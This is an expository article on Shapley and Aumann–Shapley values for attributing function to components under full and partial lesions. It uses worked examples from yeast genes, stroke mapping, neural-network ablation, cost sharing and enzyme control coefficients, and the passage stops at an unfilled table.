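# Aumann–Shapley values and path methods for partial lesions of a system's components

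## Lesions, the Shapley value and degrees of participation

A lesion study disables part of a system and records how the system's performance changes. Neurologists study patients with brain damage in this way, geneticists knock out genes in yeast, and researchers who work on artificial neural networks switch off groups of units, which is called ablation. The aim is attribution, which means working out how much each component contributes to what the whole system does. A component is any part that an investigator can lesion separately. One established way to compute these contributions is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. It is calculated from the system's performance with some components intact and the rest disabled.

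Many lesions are partial. A stroke may destroy a third of a brain region, and a drug may slow an enzyme without stopping it. The Aumann–Shapley value extends the Shapley value to such cases. It credits each component with its marginal contributions to the system's performance, added up as all components rise in equal proportion from nothing to full strength. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) develops the underlying theory for games with a continuum of players, each negligible alone. The Aumann–Shapley value is one of the path methods, which differ in the route they follow from the fully lesioned system to the intact one. In machine learning, the same formula is called integrated gradients.

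### Why one lesion at a time misleads

If two components can each do the same job alone, removing either one leaves the outcome unchanged. An investigator who removes one component at a time therefore measures no effect from either and concludes that neither matters, although the system fails when both are removed.

Backups of this kind are common enough to distort real results. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) used a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Knocking out genes singly identified 131 that contribute to growth, while knocking them out in combinations identified 215. For growth as a whole, the genes found by single knockouts still carry about 96% of the total credit. This partly supports the view that a gene with a backup is less important, since the organism can lose it with little harm. That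 view is less convincing for narrower tasks, such as making one particular amino acid. For some of these, single knockouts found only a fifth of the contributing genes, which held only 40% of the credit.

Trained neural networks have backups too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2-small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should fill in "Mary". Three attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text) contribute much of the signal for the right name. The model normally scores the right name above the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual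 effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can match in everything that can be measured about each one individually in the intact system: its activity, the effect of removing it, and the derivative of the output with respect to it. The derivative is the effect of a very slight lesion, so turning one component down a little, with everything else at full strength, can miss a backup just as removing it does.

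Single lesions can also assign too much credit. The lecture slides *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, give the example of a group that produces 1 if every member takes part and 0 otherwise. Removing any one member reduces the output from 1 to 0, so this measure credits each of the n members with the whole output, and the shares add up to n times the total.

### The outcome of a set and the Shapley value

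The remedy is to measure the outcome under combinations of lesions. Let N be the set of all n components, and let v(S) be the outcome when the components in S are intact and all the others are fully lesioned. Then v(N) is the outcome of the intact system and v(∅) is that of the fully lesioned one. The marginal contribution of component i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in outcome from restoring i when the components in S are intact.

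Now start from the fully lesioned system and restore the components one at a time in some order. Each component receives the change in outcome that occurs when it returns. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of this credit over all n! possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders R of ( v(Pᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(R)) )

Here Pᵢ(R) is the set of components that return before i in the order R. Many orders put the same components before i, and collecting them gives the version that Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, states:

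φᵢ = Σ over all S containing i of ( (|S| − 1)! · (n − |S|)! / n! ) · ( v(S) − v(S without i) )

The fraction is the share of orders in which the other members of S return first and i returns next. A single lesion measures v(N) − v(N without i), the credit component i receives when it returns last, so it gives only one term of the sum.

For the pair that back each other up, v(∅) = 0 and every other set is worth 1. The first component restored adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each averages 1/2. In the group that needs every member, only the last one restored adds anything. Each member is last in 1/n of the orders, so its share is 1/n, and the shares add up to 1.

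Four axioms characterise the rule. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference in outcome between the intact and the fully lesioned system. (Neural network researchers call this completeness, and Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, call it additivity, a name that most others use for a different axiom.) Symmetry requires equal credit for two components that make the same difference when added to every set of the others. The null player axiom gives no credit to a component that never changes the outcome. Linearity requires that if two outcomes measured on the same system, such as the scores on two tasks, are added together, each component's credit for the total equals the sum of its credits for the two outcomes. It also requires that scaling an outcome scales the credits by the same factor.

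Any method that satisfies all four conditions must be the Shapley value (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*). Subtracting v(∅) from every outcome changes no marginal contribution. The resulting table is a weighted sum of simple tables, one for each non-empty set T of components, in which the outcome is 1 if all of T is intact and 0 otherwise. In each simple table, the components outside T are null players and get nothing, while those inside T are interchangeable and get equal amounts, which efficiency fixes at 1/|T|. By linearity, each component's value in the original table is the same weighted sum of these amounts, so only one method is possible.

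Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if we impose them only on the games that arise by adding and subtracting its subgames. A subgame is the same system with attention confined to some of its components. Conclusions about one brain or one network therefore need not rest on axioms about every conceivable game.

Shapley credit cannot detect redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with the backup pair above, in which each of two identical components receives 1/2 although either is dispensable while the other is there. Two components that are useless without each other also receive 1/2 each, so the credit alone cannot distinguish a dispensable component from an indispensable one. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal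 Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, address this by computing a second number, the interaction, which is the value of the two components treated as a single unit minus the value each has when the other is gone. It is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the backup pair and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the mutually dependent pair.

### Applying the rule to lesion data

Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis (MSA) applies the Shapley value to lesions. The components are the players, a set of intact components is a coalition, and the coalition's worth is the system's performance when all the other components are lesioned. Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues (2004), in *Causal localization of neural function*, presented MSA as a way to address the limits of single lesions. A longer paper from the same year, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues' *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, tested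 it on a model of a nervous system and on data from reversible deactivation, in which an experimenter temporarily silences tissue. An earlier method from the same group, described by Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, chose the contribution values that best predicted performance after several simultaneous lesions. MSA instead uses the values determined by the Shapley axioms.

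The difficulty is the number of experiments, since n components form 2ⁿ sets, or about 4.5 quadrillion for the 52 areas of Brodmann's classic map of the cortex. Some investigators sample orders at random and average over the sample. Dixit and colleagues did this for the 256 "experts" (alternative sub-networks) of a large language model, using 1,000 of the 256! possible orders, and the computation still took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. Others measure some sets and train a statistical model to predict the rest, as Kaufman and colleagues did with 21 of the 32 possible combinations of five yeast genes. The accuracy of the credits then depends on the model. The method is still used with patients. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 272 of them, with a map of 150 brain regions and fibre tracts.

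Whichever shortcut is used, the Shapley formula requires all-or-nothing lesions. This is often natural for genes, and Deutscher and colleagues define their perturbations as complete knockouts, but it is not natural for strokes, which can destroy part of a region. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, had scans that gave the percentage of each region destroyed in each patient. The Shapley formula needed performance scores for the 256 ways in which eight regions can be wholly lesioned or wholly intact, so they trained a model to predict those scores. They got their best results by first converting the percentages to zeros and ones, counting a region as lesioned when its damage exceeded the median for that region, which discarded the graded information in the scans.

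### Participation levels and the response function

To represent partial lesions, give each component i a participation level tᵢ from 0 (fully lesioned) to 1 (intact), and let the response function F(t) = F(t₁, ..., tₙ) be the system's outcome at those levels. Neural network research already uses most of this setup. *MinShap* (2026), for example, multiplies each unit's output by a gate that is 1 if the unit belongs to the chosen set and 0 if it does not. The same gate could be set to 0.4. It is harder to say what 0.4 should mean in a brain or a cell, and even in a network, investigators have to decide whether 0 means no output, the unit's average value, or something else.

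The possible states fill a square when there are two components and a cube when there are three, and we use "cube" for any number of components. A corner is a state in which every level is 0 or 1. Full lesions reach only the corners, because v(S) is F with tᵢ = 1 for the components in S and tᵢ = 0 for the others. The Shapley value therefore depends on F only through its values at the 2ⁿ corners.

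Those corner values say very little about the rest of the cube. Consider the response function

F = t1 · t2²

which will serve as an example in the sections that follow. One can picture a process in which component 2 acts at two successive stages and component 1 at only one, so that a weakness in component 2 counts twice. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the exponent is invisible at the corners. The functions t1·t2 and t1·t2¹⁰⁰ have the same corner values, and no number of full lesions could tell the three apart. Here are those values beside the ones for the backup pair:

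| Intact components | Backup pair | F = t1·t2² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Component 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| Component 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing either one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

F is non-zero at only one corner, the intact state, so this is the two-member version of Jackson and colleagues' group. Whichever component is restored second is credited with the full value of 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each component a binary Shapley value of 1/2. The symmetry axiom requires this equal split because the two components are interchangeable at the corners.

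Partial lesions distinguish the two components. Reducing component 1 to one half while leaving component 2 intact lowers the outcome from 1 to 1/2, whereas reducing only component 2 to one half lowers it to 1/4. This gives an investigator a reason, which full lesions could not provide, to treat the components differently. Whether the credit should reflect this difference is a separate matter, since someone who expects to lose only whole components might reasonably keep the even split. The first of the two questions that partial lesions raise is what the interior of the cube adds to an attribution, and when it adds nothing.

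We must also choose a path across the square from the fully lesioned corner to the intact one. Each order in the Shapley formula already gives such a path. For example, restoring component 1 to full strength and then component 2 moves the state along two edges of the square. The Shapley value averages over all such edge paths. Intermediate levels allow infinitely many more paths, including the straight line on which both levels rise together, and a component's credit can depend on the path taken.

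## From whole components to fractions: the Aumann–Shapley value

Partial lesions enter the Shapley calculation once components can return a piece at a time instead of in a single move.

### Cutting the components into pieces

Suppose each component is cut into m equal pieces, so that restoring one piece of component i raises its participation level tᵢ by 1/m. Treating each piece as a player gives a game with n·m players, where the worth of a set of pieces is the response function F at the levels those pieces produce. For example, with two components of ten pieces each, a set with three pieces of component 1 and seven of component 2 is worth F(0.3, 0.7). This game has finitely many players, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each piece its credit, and a component's credit is the sum over its pieces.

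If F = t1·t2² and each component is split into two interchangeable halves, there are six distinct orders in which to restore them. In the order 1, 2, 1, 2, restoring the first half of component 1 leaves the outcome at 0. The first half of component 2 raises it to F(½, ½) = 1/8, the second half of component 1 raises it to F(1, ½) = 1/4, and the second half of component 2 raises it to 1. In this order, component 1 contributes 1/8 in total and component 2 contributes 7/8.

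| Order in which the halves return | Credit of component 1 | Credit of component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 5/12 | 7/12 |

Whole components can return only in the top and bottom orders, which average to the even split. The mixed orders favour component 2, because half of component 2 provides only a quarter of its full effect. Pieces of component 1 that return midway therefore add little.

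The same reasoning gives the answer for any m. A piece of component 1 raises t1 by 1/m, so it raises the outcome by t2²/m, where t2 is the level component 2 has reached by then. Component 1 has m such pieces, and its credit is therefore the average of t2² at the moment one of them returns. In a random order, a given piece of component 1 is equally likely to have 0, 1, 2, and so on up to m pieces of component 2 ahead of it. Averaging (b/m)² over those m + 1 cases gives

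credit of component 1 = (1/(m+1)) · Σ from b = 0 to m of (b/m)² = (2m + 1)/(6m)

This is 0.5 for m = 1, 0.417 for m = 2 and 0.35 for m = 10, and it approaches 1/3 as m grows. Component 2 gets the rest, which approaches 2/3. The distance from the limit is exactly 1/(6m).

Economists arrived at the same construction for goods sold in whole units. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, treats each unit of each good as a separate player, computes the Shapley value, and charges each buyer the sum for the units she takes. This requires no limit because a telephone call or a crate of cargo does not divide further. A brain region or an enzyme has no such natural unit, so any choice of m would be arbitrary, and letting m grow removes the need to choose.

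### Why random orders stay close to the straight path

Each ordering of the pieces moves the state along a staircase through the interior of the cube. As the pieces get smaller, nearly all the staircases run close to the straight path, on which all components have the same level.

This happens for the same reason that half of a well-shuffled deck contains about half of the red cards. When a share s of all the pieces has returned, those pieces are a random sample, and a large random sample contains close to a share s of every component. For two components of m pieces each, the standard deviation of either level around 1/2 at the halfway point is 1/(2√(2m − 1)). That is 0.5 for whole components (m = 1), 0.11 for ten pieces each, 0.035 for a hundred and 0.011 for a thousand.

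Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, turn this into a proof for the attribution of machine-learning predictions. They show that the probability of a component's level deviating from the straight path by ε or more at any point on the staircase is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). For a deviation of 0.1, the bound is 27% with m = 100 pieces and about four in a billion with m = 1,000.

The formula now follows in two steps. Suppose a piece of component i returns when the state is close to (s, ..., s). It adds 1/m to tᵢ, so the outcome changes by about 1/m times the partial derivative of F with respect to tᵢ at that point. Each of the component's m pieces is equally likely to return at any stage s between 0 and 1. Adding up the m pieces therefore averages the derivative over s, and in the limit the credit of component i is

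aᵢ = ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂tᵢ (s, ..., s) ds

This is the Aumann–Shapley value. The argument requires F to have continuous partial derivatives, so that a small departure from the straight path changes the derivative only slightly.

For F = t1·t2², the derivative with respect to t1 is t2², which equals s² on the straight path and integrates to 1/3. The derivative with respect to t2 is 2·t1·t2, which equals 2s² and integrates to 2/3. The piece-by-piece calculation approached the same numbers. For t1·t2, the formula gives each component 1/2, and for t1·t2¹⁰⁰ it gives 1/101 and 100/101. The binary Shapley value is 1/2 for each component in all three functions.

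The Aumann–Shapley value of component i is the outcome's response to a slight change in i when every component is at the same level s, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1. Averaging over levels lets the method detect a backup. Suppose a backup pair has the response function F = t1 + t2 − t1·t2. In the intact system, where t1 = t2 = 1, the derivative with respect to t1 is 1 − t2 = 0. On the straight path, where t1 = t2 = s, it is 1 − s, which averages to 1/2.

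### The credits add up to the total

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Let g(s) = F(s, ..., s) be the outcome when every component is at level s. All the levels rise at the same unit rate, so the derivative of g is the sum of the partial derivatives:

g′(s) = ∂F/∂t1 (s, ..., s) + ... + ∂F/∂tₙ (s, ..., s)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into g(1) − g(0), which is F(1, ..., 1) − F(0, ..., 0), and the right side into a₁ + ... + aₙ. For F = t1·t2², g(s) = s³ and g′(s) = 3s², which is the sum of the s² and 2s² found above.

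Many response functions have kinks where the derivative does not exist. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) states the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which covers the usual building blocks of neural networks. But a function can meet this condition and still have a kink along the straight path. One example is F = min(t1, t2), where the weaker component limits the outcome. Neither partial derivative exists at any point on the path, but the game among pieces still gives each component 1/2, by symmetry. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* (1988) extends the theory to games of this type, including markets in which left gloves are worthless without right ones.

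The attribution is also unstable near such a kink. With F = min(t1, 1.01·t2), component 1 is limiting along the whole straight path and gets all the credit. With F = min(t1, 0.99·t2), component 2 gets it all, so a 2% change in one coefficient moves all of the credit. Convergence is also slow here. With a thousand pieces per component, the staircases still cross the kink so often that component 1 gets only about 0.6 of the credit under min(t1, 1.01·t2). When a single component gets nearly all the credit, it is worth checking whether a second one is almost as limiting.

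### From games to telephone bills

Aumann and Shapley reached the formula from the opposite direction, starting with a continuum of players. They set out the full theory in their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. According to Mertens's *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, the book proves that a value exists and is unique for several important classes of games. It also establishes the diagonal formula, which makes each infinitesimal player's value its marginal contribution to all the players ahead of it in a random order.

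To apply this to lesions, let the infinitesimal players be the pieces of n components. Let μᵢ(S) be the fraction of component i that a set S contains, and let S have the worth F(μ₁(S), ..., μₙ(S)). A random sample from a continuum contains the same fraction of every component, so the straight path is exact without taking a limit. However, it is not obvious what a random order of a continuum is. *A Reformulation of the Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games* (2022) shows that the random-order definition works if one restricts the admissible orders, and that the result then coincides with Aumann and Shapley's axiomatic value on a standard class of smooth games. The derivation from finite pieces avoids this problem because it uses only orders of finitely many pieces.

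The first practical use was dividing the bill for a telephone system among the groups that shared it. Charging every call the cost of the last one usually fails to recover the total. If each additional call adds less to the cost than the one before, the bills fall short. Aumann–Shapley prices instead charge the average marginal cost of a call as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual size. Here tᵢ is the fraction of group i's demand that the system serves, and F is the cost. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) recount that Billera, Heath and Raanan used such prices to set telephone rates at Cornell University, and *Cost sharing* (2001) dates that work to 1978. Samet and his co-authors proposed the same prices for dividing a transport bill among destinations.

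Two 1982 papers then justified Aumann–Shapley prices without game theory. Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, showed that exactly one allocation procedure has four desirable properties. Mirman and Tauman, in *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently derived the prices from axioms stated only in terms of cost functions and quantities. This is useful for lesion studies, where players joining coalitions in random order are only a metaphor. The axioms, which a later section covers, can be stated using just the response function and the participation levels.

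Banks now use the formula to divide a portfolio's risk among business units. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025), in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, describe it as the Shapley value for fractional players, who can have any level of presence in a coalition. They also point out that if scaling every position by λ scales the risk by λ, the partial derivatives are constant along the straight path, so a unit's credit is its derivative at the full portfolio.

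The shortcut also works for any response function where multiplying all levels by s multiplies the outcome by s^d, for some fixed d. Each component's credit is then the derivative with respect to its level at the intact state, divided by d. For F = t1·t2², d = 3 and the derivatives are 1 and 2, so the credits are again 1/3 and 2/3. In such a system, slight lesions of the intact state are enough to find the right proportions of credit. The backup pair does not scale in this way, and slightly lesioning it gives no information about the credits.

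Integrated gradients treats a network's input values as the components. Let f be the network, x the input and x′ a baseline input, such as a black image. Let F(t) be the network's output when each input value i has moved a fraction tᵢ of the way from x′ᵢ to xᵢ. By the chain rule, ∂F/∂tᵢ is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the derivative of f with respect to input value i. Averaging this over the straight path from x′ to x gives the formula that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, which they identify as the Aumann–Shapley method of cost sharing.

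### Two ways to move between the binary and the continuous value

Belahcen and Mussard use the game among pieces to measure how much each change contributed when changing several facts about a loan applicant turns a rejection into an approval. For two features, the interaction at levels (t1, t2) is F(t1, t2) − F(t1, 0) − F(0, t2) + F(0, 0), the joint effect beyond what each feature achieves alone. They cut each feature into pieces, which they call micro-players, and divide the interaction by the Shapley value of the pieces. With one piece per feature, this is the ordinary Shapley rule, which splits every interaction equally. They prove that as the number of pieces grows, each feature's share converges to the integral, along the straight path, of the interaction's derivative with respect to that feature. Because the Shapley value is linear, a feature's shares of all its interactions, plus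 its effect alone, add up to its credit from the game among pieces for the whole of F.

Belahcen and Mussard test the method on F = t1·t2² plus an unrelated third term. They report shares of 0.333 and 0.667 at m = 50, although the exact values at that m are 0.337 and 0.663. They call the limit of 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and the equal split a permanent bias. The mathematics does not support so strong a claim, because the "truth" in this test is the integral along the straight path. The test confirms that the method converges to its own limit, but it gives no independent reason to prefer that limit to the equal split.

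The same caution applies to their medical example, which uses a model of heart disease to compare two patients. An equal split assigns a rise in cholesterol +0.0034 of one three-way interaction, while the game among pieces assigns it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive sign an error that their method corrects. But the interaction amounts to only about 0.01 in the model's score, and the model is built from decision trees, which the smooth limit theorem does not cover. Elsewhere the two methods mostly agree. On credit data, they rank the features differently in 17 of 138 cases. On images of digits, flipping a "1" to a "7" took four edits to the pixels ranked highest by the game among pieces, and five with the equal split's ranking.

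*Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) connects the binary Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values by grouping whole components instead of dividing them. The method puts the components in a random order and divides the order into groups of q. It raises the members of the first group together from 0 to 1 along a straight path, with everything else fully lesioned, and credits each member with its accumulated marginal effect. It then raises the next group, and so on, and averages the credits over all orders. The result is the binary Shapley value when q = 1, because each component rises alone, and the Aumann–Shapley value when q = n, because all components rise together.

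With four components, q can also take an intermediate value. Let F = t1·t2²·t3·t4. With q = 1, every component gets 1/4 of the credit. With q = 2, the outcome stays at zero until the last pair rises. Component 2 is in that pair in half of the orders, and in those orders it gets 2/3 of the credit, so its share is 1/3. With q = 4, component 2 gets 2/5.

Schut and colleagues prove that completeness and seven other properties hold for every group size, so an investigator cannot use them to choose a size. But the choice affects both the credits and the running time. On a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, they compared each method's map of pixel credits with a close estimate of the binary Shapley map, using an error measure on which a blank map scores 1. Integrated gradients scored above 1.1, worse than a blank map. Dividing the pixels into eight groups brought the error close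 to zero. On a larger image network, one random order took 0.23 seconds with eight groups and 696 seconds with single pixels.

They also deleted pixels in order of credit and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. On that larger network, the eight-group method scored 0.014 and integrated gradients 0.060, where lower is better. This test favours methods close to the binary value, because that value also describes replacing pixels completely. The advantage also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. When the credits assumed a black image and the test substituted white, integrated gradients did better, at 0.080 against 0.183.

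### Computing the value

The integral is an average, so a computer can approximate it by averaging the partial derivatives at k points on the straight path. In a neural network, one backward pass returns the derivatives for all components at once, so the approximation takes about k gradient calculations, however many components there are. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

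The position of the points matters as well as their number. Sundararajan and colleagues place them at s = 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1. For F = t1·t2² with k = 10, this gives credits of 0.385 and 0.77, which sum to 1.155 instead of 1. Moving each point to the middle of its interval gives 0.3325 and 0.665, which sum to 0.9975, with the same number of gradients.

Gradients cannot be computed directly in a brain or cell, but an investigator can estimate them by setting every component to level s, measuring the outcome, and then raising each component slightly in turn and measuring again. With n components and k levels, this takes k·(n + 1) measurements, or 530 for 52 cortical areas at ten levels, far fewer than the 2⁵² combinations of full lesions. Noise is the main obstacle. If each measurement has a standard error of 0.01 and the investigator raises a component by 0.05, the estimated slope has a standard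 error of 0.28. Averaging over ten levels reduces it to 0.09, which is still large when the outcome runs from 0 to 1.

The game among pieces needs no derivatives, so it can be used on models with jumps, such as decision trees. The worth of a set depends only on how many pieces of each component it contains, so for k components with m pieces each, Belahcen and Mussard evaluate (m + 1)ᵏ states instead of 2ᵏᵐ sets. For three components with ten pieces each, that is 1,331 states instead of about a billion sets. The number of states still grows exponentially with the number of components, and for 109 pixels they sampled random orders. They suggest starting with 5 to 10 pieces, depending on the model, and adding more until no share changes by more than 0.1 percentage points over three refinements in a row. This rule can stop too early, because small changes between neighbouring values of m can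 add up. For F = t1·t2², it stops at m = 16, when each share is still a percentage point from its limit.

Completeness provides a check on the gradient method. Sundararajan and colleagues advise comparing the sum of the credits with the measured difference between the intact and the fully lesioned outcome, and adding points if they disagree. The sum of 1.155 above would fail this check. Credits can pass it and still be wrong, because errors in different components can cancel. For F = t1² − t2², the true credits are 1 and −1. Ten points placed at 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1 give 1.1 and −1.1, which sum to the correct total of zero although each credit is off by 10%. Doubling the number of points and comparing the credits one by one reveals this error.

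## When partial lesions and full removal agree, and when they do not

The binary Shapley value depends only on the outcomes at the corners of the cube, while the Aumann–Shapley value depends on the outcomes along the straight path. A construction from 1972 shows how the two can still give the same credits.

### Reading a participation level as a probability

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, used the corner values to define a function on the whole cube. Suppose each component is either intact or fully lesioned, component i is intact with probability tᵢ, and the components vary independently. The average outcome is then

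L(t) = Σ over all sets S of ( product of tᵢ for i in S ) · ( product of 1 − tⱼ for j outside S ) · v(S)

The two products together give the probability that exactly the components in S are intact. At a corner, one set S has probability 1, so L equals the measured outcome v(S). Owen called L the multilinear extension because it is linear in each tᵢ when the other levels are fixed. It is the only function with this property that matches all the corner values. For the backup pair, the formula gives t1 + t2 − t1·t2. For F = t1·t2², it gives t1·t2, because the two functions are equal at every corner.

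Applying the Aumann–Shapley formula to L gives the binary Shapley value. The derivative of L with respect to tᵢ is the average marginal contribution of component i to a random set of the others. At position s on the straight path, each of the others is in that set with probability s, so a particular set of k components occurs with probability s^k·(1 − s)^(n−1−k). Averaging this probability over s from 0 to 1 gives k!·(n − 1 − k)!/n!, the weight in the Shapley formula. The same result follows if the components arrive at independent, uniformly random times between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, and when a component arrives at time s, each of the others has already arrived with probability s.

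Partial lesions therefore cannot change the credits if the true response function is multilinear. It would be multilinear if a component at level 0.4 worked perfectly on a random 40% of trials and failed on the rest, independently of the other components, and the outcome was an average over many trials. If the component instead worked on every trial at 40% of its strength, F could differ from L.

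### Which response functions give the same credits

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the two values agree for every starting point and end point if and only if F is the sum of a multilinear function and an additively separable one. A function is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one component, such as t1³ + √t2. In such a sum, each component is credited with the full change in its own term on any path, whatever the shape of its curve. A curved effect is therefore a reason to prefer partial lesions only if the curvature affects how components combine.

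A lesion study has only one starting point and one end point, so the values can also agree for functions outside this class. The simplest case is a system of interchangeable components, where swapping the levels of any two never changes the outcome. Both values satisfy symmetry and completeness, so they give each component an equal share. For example, both give 1/2 to each component of t1²·t2². The components must be interchangeable throughout the cube. Those of t1·t2² are interchangeable at the corners, but the two values differ.

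Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, derived formulas for x1·x2² for any start and end points. When both variables rise from 0 to 1, the formulas reproduce the credits found earlier for t1·t2². When both rise from 1 to 2, component 1 gets 36% of the credit under Shapley and 33% under Aumann–Shapley. The two values are much closer in the second case because the lowest state leaves half of each component in place, and the function is closer to multilinear over this range.

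Feng and colleagues also trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated data points from each of two functions. The first function was additive, so the two values agree on it exactly, but they differed slightly on the trained network, which was not exactly additive. The differences were larger for the second function, which contained interactions, but Feng and colleagues considered them small enough to choose between the methods by convenience. That advice may not apply to lesions, because they started from the middle of each variable's range, whereas a full lesion often takes a component to a level at which the whole system stops.

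### Products of powers

The running example belongs to a family in which the difference is easy to calculate. Let

F = t1^m1 · t2^m2 · ... · tn^mn

with positive exponents that add up to d. The derivative with respect to tᵢ on the straight path is mᵢ·s^(d−1), which integrates to mᵢ/d. The Aumann–Shapley value therefore divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. The binary Shapley value is 1/n for each component, since the outcome is zero unless all of them are present.

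The exponent mᵢ is also roughly the percentage by which the outcome falls when component i is lowered by 1%, whatever the levels of the others. If every component in t1·t2² wears down by 1%, the outcome falls by about 3%, and component 2 accounts for two thirds of the loss. These shares are useful for deciding where to spend on maintenance, but the equal split is better for identifying components the system cannot do without, because losing either one entirely reduces the outcome to zero.

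Linearity extends the rule to any polynomial, since each term can be divided separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare the two methods on the cube of a sum, which in participation levels is

(5·t1 + t2)³ = 125·t1³ + 75·t1²·t2 + 15·t1·t2² + t2³

The first and last terms involve one component each. Aumann–Shapley divides the 75 in the ratio 2 to 1 and the 15 in the ratio 1 to 2, so component 1 gets 125 + 50 + 5 = 180 of the total 216. Shapley divides both mixed terms equally, so component 1 gets 125 + 37.5 + 7.5 = 170. Sundararajan and Najmi report the same figures and find the Aumann–Shapley answer somewhat more principled because 180 to 36 is the same ratio as 5 to 1.

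In a lesion study, the example could be two patches of identical tissue, one five times the size of the other, in a system that depends only on the total amount. If an anatomist redraws the map to divide the large patch into five equal ones, all six patches are interchangeable and each gets a Shapley credit of 36. The large patch's total Shapley credit then rises from 170 to 180 although the tissue has not changed, while its Aumann–Shapley credit is 180 on both maps. This consistency favours Aumann–Shapley when the boundaries between components are a convention, as they often are in brain maps. The argument is weaker for genes, whose boundaries do not depend on the investigator.

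### A chain of enzymes

A metabolic pathway turns a nutrient into a product through a series of reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme. The flux J is the rate at which the product forms. A simple model treats the steps as resistances in series:

J = 1 / (a1/e1 + a2/e2 + ... + an/en)

Here eᵢ is the amount of enzyme i as a fraction of normal, which serves as its participation level, and aᵢ is the resistance of step i when eᵢ = 1. Removing any enzyme makes the resistance of its step infinite and stops the flux, so the binary Shapley value is 1/n for every enzyme, whatever the resistances aᵢ.

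On the straight path, every enzyme is at level s and the flux is s times its normal value. The derivative of J with respect to eᵢ is aᵢ/(a1 + ... + an)² at every point on the path. Dividing by the normal flux gives enzyme i the share aᵢ/(a1 + ... + an). With resistances of 1, 2 and 7, the shares are 10%, 20% and 70%, whereas full removal gives each enzyme 33%.

Biochemists call these shares flux control coefficients. Stitt (2026), in *Tobacco ‘antisense’ lines with a stepwise reduction in Rubisco*, recounts how Kacser and Burns, who published their theory in 1973, proposed studying a pathway by lowering one enzyme slightly and measuring the change in flux, an approach that became known as metabolic control analysis. The coefficient is the fractional change in flux divided by the fractional change in the enzyme. It is 1 if the enzyme alone controls the flux and 0 if the enzyme is in excess.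 In the chain, the coefficients are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

The match with the Aumann–Shapley shares follows from the two definitions and is not limited to this formula. *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks* explains that doubling every enzyme doubles every flux if the concentrations at the ends of the pathway are fixed and an enzyme catalyses each reaction. Each enzyme's credit is then its derivative at the intact state, as with portfolio risk. The same scaling makes the control coefficients sum to 1, which is the completeness property. *Pathway Thermodynamics Highlights Kinetic Obstacles in Central Metabolism* points out that changes to a pathway can therefore only redistribute control among its enzymes. The match fails if an outside source feeds the pathway at a fixed rate, because extra enzyme cannot then double the flux.

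Measured coefficients depend on the size of the lesion. *Energetics of Glucose Metabolism*, which simulates the breakdown of glucose, notes that the sum approaches 1 only as the change becomes small. For the chain with resistances of 1, 2 and 7, lowering one enzyme at a time gives these ratios of lost flux to lost enzyme:

| Size of the lesion | Enzyme 1 | Enzyme 2 | Enzyme 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
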